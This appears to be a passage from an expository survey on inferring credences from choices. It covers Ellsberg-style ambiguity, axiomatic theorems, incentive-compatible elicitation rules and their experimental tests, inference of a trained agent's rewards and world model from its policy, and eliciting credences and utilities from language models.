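- The person has a credence of 1/3 in each colour but dislikes unknown odds, and squares the credence in an event when its chance is unknown. The weights are then 1/3 for A, 1/9 for B, 4/9 for C and 2/3 for D.

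In the first description, the person has no definite opinion about whether black or red is more likely. In the second, they are less confident in black than in red, and in the third, they are equally confident in both. We can't tell from the choices among the four tickets which description is correct.

Kopylov (2003) reports Ellsberg's conclusion that we might do better not to apply Savage's postulates in some circumstances where they seem unacceptable. Kopylov develops this into a theory of subjective probability that covers only events the agent treats as ordinary risks. In Ellsberg's urn, these would naturally be red, with a probability of 1/3, and "black or yellow", with a probability of 2/3. On this approach, we do not try to find a probability for black alone.

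### Probabilities without expected utility

Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, derive probabilities from preferences without assuming expected utility. They drop Savage's P2 and strengthen his P4. Under the stronger P4, consider two events that exclude each other, such as rain and snow. If the agent prefers getting the better of two prizes in rain and the worse in snow to the reverse, it must do so for every pair of prizes, whatever it gets in dry weather. The other main assumptions, including complete preferences and finely divisible events, are much like Savage's.

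An agent that meets these conditions is *probabilistically sophisticated*. There is exactly one probability function such that the agent's preferences depend only on how probable each act makes each prize, and the agent never prefers a dominated lottery. So the theorem gives numerical credences, but no formula for valuing lotteries and therefore no unique utilities. If the agent with *r*(*x*) = *x*² has a rich enough set of events, the theorem applies and assigns E a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.49. The conditions allow Allais's choices but exclude Ellsberg's, because Ellsberg's depend on what the tickets pay if the ball is yellow.

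Neth's theorem assumes still less about rationality. It only constrains preferences between bets with two prizes:

| Axiom | What it requires | Who violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome Independence | This is the same as Savage's P4. | someone who would rather bet $1 on rain than on snow, but $2 on snow than on rain |
| Non-Degeneracy | The agent prefers some prize to another. | the Zen monk |
| Restricted Ordering | The agent's ranking of bets with the same two prizes is complete and transitive. | someone with no opinion on whether rain tomorrow is likelier than life on Mars |
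| Certain Prize | A bet is never better than its better prize for certain, or worse than its worse prize for certain. | someone who enjoys the thrill of gambling |
| Alternative Prize | If two bets also win in a further event that excludes both original ones, the agent's preference between them stays the same. | someone who makes Ellsberg's choices |
| Event Richness | This is Savage's P6, limited to bets with two prizes. | anyone who distinguishes only finitely many states |

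The first five axioms hold exactly when the agent's betting preferences order events as de Finetti required. These axioms give only an ordering, which may fit many probability functions or, as in the example with five horses, none. With Event Richness, exactly one probability function fits the ordering. Neth acknowledges that the result depends mainly on this axiom. He suggests combining the theorem with comparativism, so that an agent that violates Event Richness could still be more confident in some events than in others.

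The theorem doesn't require measurable utilities, so it holds even for an agent that only distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. It also holds for agents that make the choices in the Allais paradox, prefer dominated lotteries, or can't compare a career as a doctor with one as a rock star.

Advice can be useful to agents who may not maximise expected utility. In Neth's example, Ann would rather win $1 if a marble is red than if it is black, so she thinks red is more likely. She must then choose between two tickets that both pay $2 if the marble is yellow. One also pays $1 if it is red, and the other $1 if it is black. We can advise her to take the first, because it dominates the second by her own credences. The axioms don't guarantee that she would have chosen it anyway, so the advice isn't empty in the way that Meacham and Weisberg describe.

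Weaker axioms don't solve the problem of state-dependent utility. If the downhearted husband can divide events finely enough, both newer theorems assign him the wrong credences in the same way as Savage's. Neither can be used to detect the change in Holmes's credences, because his preferences stayed the same.

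## Elicitation methods and what each one assumes

The theorems use an agent's preferences among a vast number of acts. Experimenters usually have time for only one or two questions about each event, so they tie a reward to the answer and design it so that an agent with a credence of 0.7 does best by answering "0.7". Economists call such a scheme *incentive compatible*. No scheme is incentive compatible for every possible agent, and the common ones differ in what they assume about the agent's utilities and its combination rule.

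### Betting prices

The oldest method asks for the highest price the agent would pay for a ticket worth £1 if E happens. Suppose the agent's credence in E is *p*, and its utility is proportional to money. If it buys at price *x*, it gains 1 − *x* if E happens and loses *x* otherwise, so its expected gain is

*p*(1 − *x*) − (1 − *p*)*x* = *p* − *x*

If a bet pays £1 when an event occurs, the highest price worth paying for it is *p* pounds, where *p* is the agent's credence in the event. But a buyer that expects to pay whatever it names has a reason to name less. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's 1964 method removes that reason by drawing the price at random. The agent buys at the random price if it is no higher than the price the agent named. Suppose the agent's credence is 0.7. If it names 60 pence, it misses some purchases worth making, such as one at 65 pence. If it names 80 pence, it may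 have to buy at 75.

The method fails if utility isn't proportional to money, as with the earlier agent whose credence was 1/2 but who would pay at most 38 pence. It also fails if the agent follows another combination rule. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.7, utility proportional to money and the weighting function *r*(*x*) = *x*² would pay at most 49 pence.

Buying the ticket must also not change how likely the event is. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who is confident that he won't buy any bets today. He shouldn't pay even 10 pence for a bet that he won't buy any, because buying it would make him lose it.

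### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* pays the agent according to the number it reports and whether the event happens. The rule is *proper* if an agent that maximises its expected score does best by reporting its credence. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to assess weather forecasts. In one version, an agent that reports *r* receives £[1 − (1 − *r*)²] if E happens and £(1 − *r*²) if it doesn't. Its expected payment is

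*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *r* = *p*. Any other report costs the agent the square of the error, so an error of 0.1 costs a penny.

Now suppose the agent's utility is the square root of the payment, and its credence in E is 0.8. An honest report pays 96 pence if E happens and 36 pence if not, with utilities of about 0.98 and 0.6. The expected utility is 0.904. Reporting 0.74 instead pays about 93 pence or 45 pence, and the expected utility rises to 0.907. To find the best report, we maximise

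0.8 · √(1 − (1 − *r*)²) + 0.2 · √(1 − *r*²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives *r* ≈ 0.737. The agent gives up a little money in the likely case to get more in the unlikely one. An observer who assumed that the agent's report equaled its credence would therefore underestimate that credence by about six points.

An observer who knows the utility function can undo the distortion and recover 0.8. Under other combination rules, the observer can't always recover the credence. For example, suppose an agent has utility proportional to money and the weighting function *r*(*x*) = *x*². If its credence is anywhere between about 0.29 and 0.71, its best report is exactly 1/2, which guarantees it 75 pence. From that report, the observer can infer only that the credence lies in that range.

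### Paying with chances of a prize

In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, Hossain and Okui (2010) remove the problem of curved utility by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. The agent reports *r*, and the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1. If E happens, the agent wins if the number exceeds (1 − *r*)². If E doesn't happen, it wins if the number exceeds *r*². Its chance of winning is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)² if E happens and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't, the same numbers that the quadratic rule pays in pounds. Its overall chance of winning is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)², which is again highest when *r* = *p*. Since the agent either wins the prize or doesn't, the shape of its utility function between those outcomes makes no difference.

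This argument requires only that the agent prefer a higher overall chance of the prize to a lower one, not that it maximize expected utility. Hossain and Okui show that the rule also works under a version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, as long as losing never counts as a gain. But the agent has to combine its credence in E with the stated chances into one overall chance. If it would rather have similar chances of winning whether or not E is true, it will shift its report towards 1/2, as a risk-averse agent does under the quadratic rule.

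### Matching probabilities

Anscombe and Aumann's method measures an agent's *matching probability* for an event E, which is the known chance of a prize that the agent finds exactly as good as getting the same prize if E occurs. This probability equals the agent's credence in E if the agent treats that credence like a known chance and values the prize equally whether or not E occurs.

Edi Karni proposed a way to elicit matching probabilities in 2009, which others had suggested less formally before him. The agent reports *r*, and the experimenter draws a number *k* between 0 and 1. If *k* is at most *r*, the agent gets the prize if E happens. If *k* is greater, the agent gets the prize with chance *k*. An agent with a credence of 0.8 that reports 0.7 will sometimes receive a 75% chance when it would have preferred to bet on E. Reporting 0.9 could leave it betting on E when it could have had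 an 85% chance. An honest report gives it the option it prefers for every *k*. (Its overall chance of winning is *pr* + (1 − *r*²)/2, which is also highest at *r* = *p*.)

The agent with the weighting function *r*(*x*) = *x*² now answers correctly, because it applies the same weights to the bet on E and to the known chance. This method still gives wrong answers for an agent that dislikes unknown odds. In Ellsberg's urn, the person who squares credences when the chance is unknown has a matching probability of 1/9 for black and 4/9 for "red or yellow". These sum to 5/9 instead of 1, so an observer can see that something is wrong, but can't tell whether the person has unusual credences or an unusual attitude to unknown odds.

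### When the prize is worth more if the event happens

Using a single prize doesn't remove the problem of state-dependent utility. Suppose the agent's credence in E is 1/2, and the prize is worth 2 units if E happens and 1 unit if it doesn't. A bet on E is worth 1/2 · 2 = 1. A known chance *q* of the prize may pay off in either case, so it is worth

*q* · (1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · 1) = 1.5*q*

The agent is indifferent when *q* = 2/3, the same wrong answer that Savage's method gave for the downhearted husband's credence in his wife's survival. The agent's matching probability for not-E is 1/3, so the two add up to 1 and the check that exposed the Ellsberg case does not detect the error. The agent also reports 2/3 under the binarised rule. Betting prices and the quadratic rule give 2/3 too if utility is proportional to money within each state.

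Outside stakes can have the same effect even if the agent values total wealth the same way in every state. Suppose a market trader's utility is the square root of her wealth, and she will have £9 if tomorrow is dry and nothing if it rains. A prize of £16 raises her utility from 0 to 4 in rain, but only from 3 to 5 in dry weather. If her credence in rain is 1/2, her matching probability for rain is 2/3.

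Hossain and Okui cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can elicit an agent's probability for an event in which it has a stake, unless the observer completely knows the agent's utility function. They add that people rarely have a stake in a random draw created for an experiment. Outside the laboratory, though, people often have a stake in the events whose likelihood we want to know.

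An observer who knows only roughly how the prize's value depends on E can still put bounds on the agent's credence. For example, if the agent's matching probability is 2/3, and the prize is worth between half and twice as much to the agent if E happens as if it doesn't, the agent's credence in E must lie between 1/2 and 4/5.

### Do people answer truthfully?

Experimenters usually check answers against the truth by telling participants the chance of an event and then asking how likely it is. Hossain and Okui did this with 153 students in Japan, using an urn of 100 balls whose colours the students knew. Each student made one paid report under the quadratic rule and one under the binarised rule. The average squared error was 170 under the quadratic rule and 106 under the binarised rule, or typical errors of about 13 and 10 percentage points. When the true chance rose by 10 points, reports rose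 on average by 8.4 points under the quadratic rule and 9.2 under the binarised rule.

Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, compared the rules in separate groups, with a total of 120 participants. They note that Hossain and Okui excluded some large errors from their analysis, and they excluded nothing from their own. For chances other than 50%, risk-averse participants were off by an average of 15 points under the quadratic rule and 9 under the binarised rule. Other participants' errors did not differ significantly between the rules.

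These results favour the binarised rule, but reports under it were still distorted. Excluding the even urn, the true chances in Erkal and colleagues' urns were on average 32.5 points from 50%. Under the binarised rule, risk-averse participants' reports were only 25 points from 50%, and the other groups' reports were even closer.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the payments themselves cause such errors. Students at the University of Pittsburgh were told the chance (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, then reported how likely this was. The binarised rule determined their chance of winning $8. Each version of the experiment had about 60 students and gave them different information about the rule. Danz and colleagues counted any answer other than the stated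 chance as false.

| Information about the payment | False reports, all chances | False reports, chances other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| a statement that accurate answers maximise the chance of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| the statement and a verbal description of the rule | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| the statement, the description and the chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| all of these and a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

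When participants could see their chances of winning on screen, 85% gave at least one false report in ten rounds, and false reports shifted towards 50% more often than towards the nearer extreme. In another version, students saw their chances of winning only after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

The numbers on the screen may explain the pull towards the centre. When the stated chance of red is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, but it looks like a good trade because the gain if the urn is blue is larger than the loss if it is red. The calculator, which showed the overall chance, removed only some of the errors.

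Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people the pairs of chances without asking them to report a belief. Although participants were told that the red ticket had a 20% or 30% chance of counting, most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. So confusion about how to report a belief can't be the whole explanation.

Hiding the payments may not give accurate credences in general, because students who didn't know their chances of winning only had to repeat a number they had just read. That is easier than reporting a credence nobody has stated for them. A further experiment by Danz and colleagues tested credences of this second kind by having 147 students do sums in groups of four and then report how likely they were to have ranked first. Among students who didn't see the chances of winning, men rated their chance of ranking first 15 points higher than women with similar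 results did. An earlier study that paid people for guessing their rank had also found men more confident. Among students who saw the chances of winning, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. Someone using those students' reports would have concluded, probably wrongly, that men and women were equally confident.

In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This supports the statistical analysis, but repeating the experiment with new participants would be a stronger test.

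The way an experimenter asks for a matching probability also matters. Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, compared two versions of Karni's mechanism, one in which people state a number and one in which a clock raises the known chance until they prefer it to the bet. With enough naïve participants, the clock gave more accurate results, partly because more people followed the best strategy. Tsakas (2019) proved that honesty still isn't *obviously dominant* with a rising clock, meaning that the worst possible result of honesty can be worse than the best result of deviating. Honesty is obviously dominant with Tsakas's falling clock.

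Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision. For example, we could let the agent choose once between a prize if E happens and a 30% chance of the same prize. The choice only shows whether its credence is above or below 0.3, but an agent with a credence of 0.8 would lower its chance of winning by 50 percentage points if it chose the 30% chance. Under the binarised rule, reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers that chance by only one point. When the incentives for reporting an exact number are this weak, a bound from a simple choice may be better evidence of the agent's credence.

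All the methods in the table also assume that the agent can't influence the event, and the first five assume that no outside stake changes what the payment is worth to the agent.

| Method | What it identifies | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Betting price, with a random price | the credence | expected utility; utility proportional to money and the same in every state |
| Quadratic score | the credence | the same as for betting prices |
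| Binarised score | the credence | the agent combines its credence with stated chances and prefers a higher overall chance of the prize; the prize is worth the same in every state |
| Matching probability | the credence | the agent treats its credence like a known chance and prefers higher chances; the prize is worth the same in every state |
| One choice between a bet and a known chance | an upper or lower bound on the credence | the same as for matching probabilities |
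| Matching probability when the prize's value may depend on the event | the ratio of credence times value for E to credence times value for not-E | expected utility; the agent treats its credence like a known chance |

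## Inferring a trained agent's beliefs from its policy

Elicitation methods reward the agent with something it wants. An observer may not know what a trained artificial agent wants, but they can often give it instructions and watch what it does in as many situations as they like.

A delivery robot in a loading bay might drive up a ramp, reaching the dock with probability 0.8 and sliding back into the bay with probability 0.2. The bay and the dock are *states*, meaning situations the agent moves between, unlike the states in Savage's framework. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state. A *reward* is a number the designers assign to each step, and *reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy to earn more reward.

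*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and models that generate video. Here it means the probabilities an agent assigns to the results of its actions, so the robot's world model includes its credence that the ramp will take it to the dock.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose the designers give the robot a reward of 10 for reaching the dock by the ramp and 0 for sliding back. The lift always works but is slower, so it earns 7. The ramp has an expected reward of 8, so the robot learns to take it.

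A second robot might value reaching the dock by the ramp at 5 and sliding back at 20. The ramp is still worth 0.8 · 5 + 0.2 · 20 = 8 to it, so it also prefers the ramp to the lift. Both robots would earn the same reward in training, so we can't tell from that reward which one we have. They behave differently only if something changes, such as ice that lowers the ramp's chance of success to 0.5. The ramp is then worth 5 to the first robot, which takes the lift, and 12.5 to the second, which keeps driving up the ramp.

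Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study which changes of reward leave various kinds of data the same, even if the data are unlimited. They call the change in this example *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the expected reward. They prove that it allows almost anything in a new environment. For every action whose results have different probabilities there, the expected reward could take any value at all. (The proof assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads.)

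*Potential shaping* also leaves the best policy the same. We give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts reward at each step. Over an endless run, the discounted extra terms all cancel except −Φ for the starting state, so the total reward changes by the same amount whatever the robot does. A robot that gets a bonus for approaching the dock and a corresponding penalty for moving away can therefore have the same policy as one rewarded only for deliveries.

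An observer can rule out more rewards if the agent makes mistakes in a regular pattern. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses each action with probability proportional to *e*^(β*V*), where *V* is the action's value and β measures how reliably the agent picks the best one. The table assumes the observer knows β and the environment.

| What the observer sees | Changes of reward that make no difference |
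|---|---|
| every optimal action in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| the policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| error-free comparisons of short sequences of steps | multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, and in some environments any change that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero |
| the same comparisons with Boltzmann errors | only changes to the rewards for impossible steps |

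An agent's comparisons reveal more when it sometimes makes errors than when it makes none, because it errs more often when two values are close, so the error rate shows how far apart they are. But Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends on the exact form of the errors, and that people rarely fit the assumed formula.

The observer knows the true transition probabilities in all these cases. If we also let the robot's credences vary, we face the problem of state-dependent utility again. A credence of 0.4 that it will reach the dock and a value of 20 for doing so fit its choice of the ramp as well as a credence of 0.8 and a value of 10.

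### Goals and ways of planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how the agent turns rewards into actions. They call this step the *planner*, and it includes all the agent's biases and false beliefs. Even an observer who knows the environment and the complete policy can't rule out any reward, because one possible planner produces that policy whatever the reward is.

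One might hope to exclude such explanations because they are contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. At least three useless explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 0 for everything | follows the policy whatever the reward |
| 1 for any action that follows the policy, 0 for any other | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
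| −1 for any action that follows the policy, 0 for any other | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Every correct explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these three contain little else. Simplicity also can't distinguish an explanation from one that reverses both the goal and the planning. A robot that wants to make deliveries and plans well behaves just like one that wants to prevent deliveries and plans as badly as possible. The two explanations are about equally simple, because inserting two minus signs turns a program for one into a program for the other.

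These results depend on the programming language, since we could design one in which the right explanation is the shortest. They hold for languages in which simple operations such as reversing a sign have short programs. The claim that the right explanation is *more* complex than the useless ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what is rational. The conjecture is plausible for people, but less so for a robot that plans well, because "maximise deliveries" may be a very short description of its policy. For both people and robots, there is still the problem of the mirror-image explanation, in which the agent has the opposite goal and plans to do as badly at it as possible.

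The theorems of Ramsey and Savage avoid this problem by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, which fixes the planner. An observer who assumes less must still assume something about the planner or the reward that behaviour alone can't establish.

### Inferring goals and beliefs together

If we assume the robot is Boltzmann-rational, we can sometimes infer both its values and its credences from the same choices. Suppose it can take the ramp, take the lift or stay in the bay. It is certain that the lift works, values reaching the dock equally by either route, and gives the bay a value of 0. It takes the lift 7.4 times as often as it stays, and the ramp 5 times as often as it stays. The natural logarithms of these ratios are about 2 and 1.6. They equal β times the value of each option, so the robot's credence that the ramp will work is 1.6/2 = 0.8.

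This is Ramsey's formula with the logarithms in place of differences in utility. β cancels, so we don't need to know it. But we have to assume that the robot values the dock the same however it gets there. If it values the dock twice as much when it arrives by the ramp, its credence is only 0.4.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, estimate both the reward and the transition probabilities from recorded behaviour. They report more accurate estimates of both in a synthetic environment and in a transfer learning task. But they aim to estimate the actual transition probabilities, which match the agent's credences only if the agent is right about them. Others try to infer the agent's beliefs. For example, *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites work by Baker, Saxe and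 Tenenbaum on attributing beliefs and desires jointly.

### Extracting probabilities from a competent agent

An observer who can choose the agent's goals has an easier task. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is good enough at achieving varied goals, its policy contains approximate transition probabilities for its environment, and they give a procedure for extracting them.

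The procedure uses simple goals such as "reach the dock eventually" or "be in the bay at the next step", which we can put in sequence or join with "or". The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 90% of the time and δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

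The environment must have fixed transition probabilities and finitely many states, each of which the agent can reach from every other. The agent must see which state it is in and must not choose actions at random.

To find the probability that the ramp leads to the dock, we tell the robot to do one of two things:

- honk, then try the ramp ten times and reach the dock *at most* *k* times
- flash its lights, then try the ramp ten times and reach the dock *more than* *k* times

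The robot has to commit itself with its first action, so we don't need to watch it try the ramp. We ask again with different values of *k*. If the true probability is 0.8, the chances and the best first actions are as follows:

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | flash |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | flash |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | honk |
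| 9 | 89% | 11% | honk |

If a perfect robot starts honking at *k* = 8, the probability must lie between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 attempts, it would start honking at *k* = 80, which narrows the range to between 0.794 and 0.804.

An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong point. If δ is 0.5, it can still flash at *k* = 8, because 38% is more than half of 62%. It can't honk at *k* = 7, because 32% is less than half of 68%. So it must switch at 8 or 9. In general, if we ask about *N* attempts and divide the switching point by *N*, our estimate of the true probability *p* is off by at most

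√( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*N*(1 − δ)) )

(The theorem states this in terms of the goal's depth, 2*N* + 1.) If *p* is 0.8 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.14 with 10 attempts, 0.045 with 100 and 0.014 with 1,000. The bound is less useful for rare results. If *p* is 0.01, the bound is 0.011 with 100 attempts, so an agent can meet the theorem's conditions without distinguishing a 1% risk from no risk.

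### Where the numbers come from

Each of the robot's choices is between two events, and it either achieves its goal or doesn't. Its choices are therefore like bets with a single prize, which show only which of the two events it considers more likely. We can still infer numerical probabilities because the events consist of repeated attempts, each with the same probability of success whatever happened on the others. We can use these repetitions in place of a reference lottery.

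*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler comparisons are enough. For example, we can ask the robot to choose between reaching the dock several times in a row and sliding back on a single attempt. If *p* is 0.8, seven successes in a row (21%) are more likely than one slide (20%), but eight in a row (17%) are less likely. We could therefore infer from a perfect robot's choices that *p* lies between about 0.796 and 0.812. Richens and colleagues use such comparisons in their experiment.

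The method fails without repetition. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good only at goals for the next step, its policy places no bounds on any transition probability. If the robot prefers the ramp to a second ramp, the ramp must be at least as likely to get it to the dock, but both probabilities could be close to 0 or close to 1.

We also have to know that the agent is pursuing the goal we gave it. Suppose the robot likes flashing its lights, and values success twice as much if it started by flashing them. With ten attempts, it would switch at 9 instead of 8, and we would estimate its credence as 0.9 instead of 0.8. With 100 attempts, it would switch at 82 instead of 80, and we would estimate 0.82. A preference like this has no more effect than a failure rate of 0.5, so the error bound still shrinks as we add attempts. With ordinary bets, by contrast, a prize worth twice as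 much in one state made a credence of 1/2 look like 2/3 however precisely we measured it. The same error returns here if every arrival at the dock doubles the value of achieving the goal. A robot with a credence of 1/2 will then choose as if it were 2/3, no matter how many attempts we ask about.

Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, not that it meets rationality axioms like Savage's, which they say current agents don't satisfy. They argue that assuming competence is easier to defend than assuming agents have world models, because we can measure competence. But the measure of competence, the failure rate, compares the agent with the best possible policy, and that policy's chance of success depends on the probabilities we are trying to find. We could measure the failure rate where we already know those probabilities, then assume the agent is equally competent elsewhere.

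### Randomness and hidden states

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2. An agent with δ = 1/2 could choose between honking and flashing by coin toss every time and reveal nothing. The error bound is larger for agents that choose at random. With *p* = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and 100 attempts, it is 0.073 instead of 0.045. The observer also has to know which first action is more likely, which may require asking each question many times.

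The theorem also holds for agents that can't fully see which state they are in. Suppose the bay and the dock look the same to the robot. It can still carry out either option by moving at random until it has tried the ramp often enough, although it won't know when it has succeeded. To choose the better option, it only needs to know how likely the ramp is to work. Cifuentes points out that this depends on stating goals in terms of the hidden states and setting no time limit. If we state the goals in terms of what the robot sees, and everything looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so we can't recover them from it.

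### Credence or true probability?

Suppose the ramp works 80% of the time but the robot's credence that it will work is 0.5. With ten attempts, the robot starts honking at *k* = 5. It then has a 3% chance of success when it could have had 97%. An observer who assumes the robot is competent would infer its credence correctly but would also conclude, wrongly, that the ramp works half the time.

Richens and colleagues aim to recover the true probabilities, but they note that the same procedure recovers the agent's own probabilities if we assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own world model rather than in the real environment. We then have to assume that it has a world model, whereas the original theorem proves that a competent agent's policy contains one. This version is closer to Savage's theorem but demands less of the agent than Savage's does. The observer needs only the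 agent's top choice for each goal, not a ranking of all acts, and the agent's choices don't have to be perfectly consistent with its beliefs.

Their experiment shows the difference between the two targets. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned a world model and used it to choose their actions, but the procedure had access only to their choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

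| Steps in training | Average error, goals of depth 10 | Average error, goals of depth 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals barely reduced the error for the agents with little training, probably because the procedure's estimates were already close to these agents' own inaccurate probabilities. So the experiment is good evidence that the procedure can measure an explicit world model. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that agents without an explicit model must have an implicit one.

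It's also unclear whether an implicit model consists of credences. A robot could follow a huge table that lists the best first action for every goal. We could extract accurate probabilities from the table, but the robot might have no internal state that functions as a credence that the ramp will work. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. A constructivist can still count the extracted probabilities as credences, but a realist would want to look inside the robot. Looking inside could also reveal credences that can't be inferred from the policy, since a robot may know exactly how often the ramp works but plan so badly that its choices don't show it.

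## Eliciting credences from language models

We can ask a language model how likely the ramp is to work, which we can't do with the delivery robot. We can also offer the model bets, repeat each question hundreds of times from the same starting point, and read the numbers from which it produces its answers. Researchers have done all of this, mostly since 2024. Their experiments produce many numbers, and working out which of them are credences takes some care.

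### What counts as a choice

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls the draw. At temperature 1 the program uses the probabilities as they are, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token.

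Suppose we describe two tickets and tell the model to reply only "A" or "B". We could treat a single reply as its choice, ask many times and record how often it replies "A", or read off the probability of the token "A". If the model answers immediately at temperature 1, the frequency approaches the token probability as we repeat the question. If it reasons in writing first, the frequency averages over many different pieces of reasoning, while each token probability applies only to the piece of reasoning before it.

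*Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains why it is a mistake to treat a token's probability as a credence, even when the token is "yes" and the question is whether it will rain. A model might report the same coin toss result as "Heads" or as "The coin landed on Heads". Its probability for that result is then split between the two wordings, and the split reflects how people write rather than how likely heads is.

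Token probabilities also depend on the instructions. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that a bent coin will land heads. If we ask it to guess the next toss and it maximizes its chance of being right, it should answer "heads" every time, so the token probability of "heads" should be 1. If we ask it to write a realistic record of tosses, "heads" should have a probability of about 0.7. And if we ask for the chance of heads, the token probability of "70%" is only the probability that the model gives that report. So a token probability measures how likely the model is to give a particular answer and, like the robot's policy, is evidence about credences that we still have to interpret.

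### From frequencies to numbers

As with the Boltzmann-rational robot, how often a language model chooses one option over another can show how far apart the two options' values are, but only if we assume a model of the noise. Two noise models are common.

In Louis Thurstone's model, the value of each option varies from one occasion to the next according to a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The agent takes whichever option is worth more at the time, so

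P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Duncan Luce's model, usually called *softmax* in this setting, is the Boltzmann rule from the robot example.

The credence we infer can depend on which model of noisy choice we use. Suppose a language model chooses a prize over nothing 99.9% of the time, and chooses a ticket over nothing 84% of the time, where the ticket pays the same prize if E happens. If getting nothing has value 0 and the language model maximises expected utility apart from the noise, its credence in E is the value of the ticket divided by the value of the prize. Luce's model makes these values proportional to the logarithms of the odds, which are 1.66 for the ticket and 6.91 for the prize, so the credence is 0.24. Thurstone's model with equal variances makes them proportional to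 0.99 and 3.09, so the credence is 0.32. Both models of choice fit the two frequencies perfectly.

More choices can help us decide between the noise models, but the differences are small. If *x* beats *y* 84% of the time and *y* beats *z* 84% of the time, *x* should beat *z* 97.7% of the time according to Thurstone's model and 96.5% according to Luce's. We would need many answers to tell these apart. Ten are certainly too few, since an option with a true frequency of 75% will win all ten about 6% of the time.

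### Utilities fitted to pairwise choices

The largest early experiment of this kind was about values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which state of the world they would prefer. They typically asked each question ten times at temperature 1, presented each pair in both orders, and fitted Thurstone's model to the answers. More capable models had more decisive and consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

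These choices are good evidence that the models order the outcomes. But the sizes of the gaps between utilities come from Thurstone's formula, so we need other evidence for them. Lotteries with stated chances provide some. If $100 has a fitted utility of 8 and $0 has 2, a 50% chance of each should have a fitted utility of 5. Mazeika and colleagues found that the errors in such predictions were smaller for more capable models. This supports more than an ordering of outcomes, because changing the relative sizes of the gaps would make the predictions less accurate even if the order stayed the same. But it isn't evidence about the models' own credences, since the experimenters supplied the chances.

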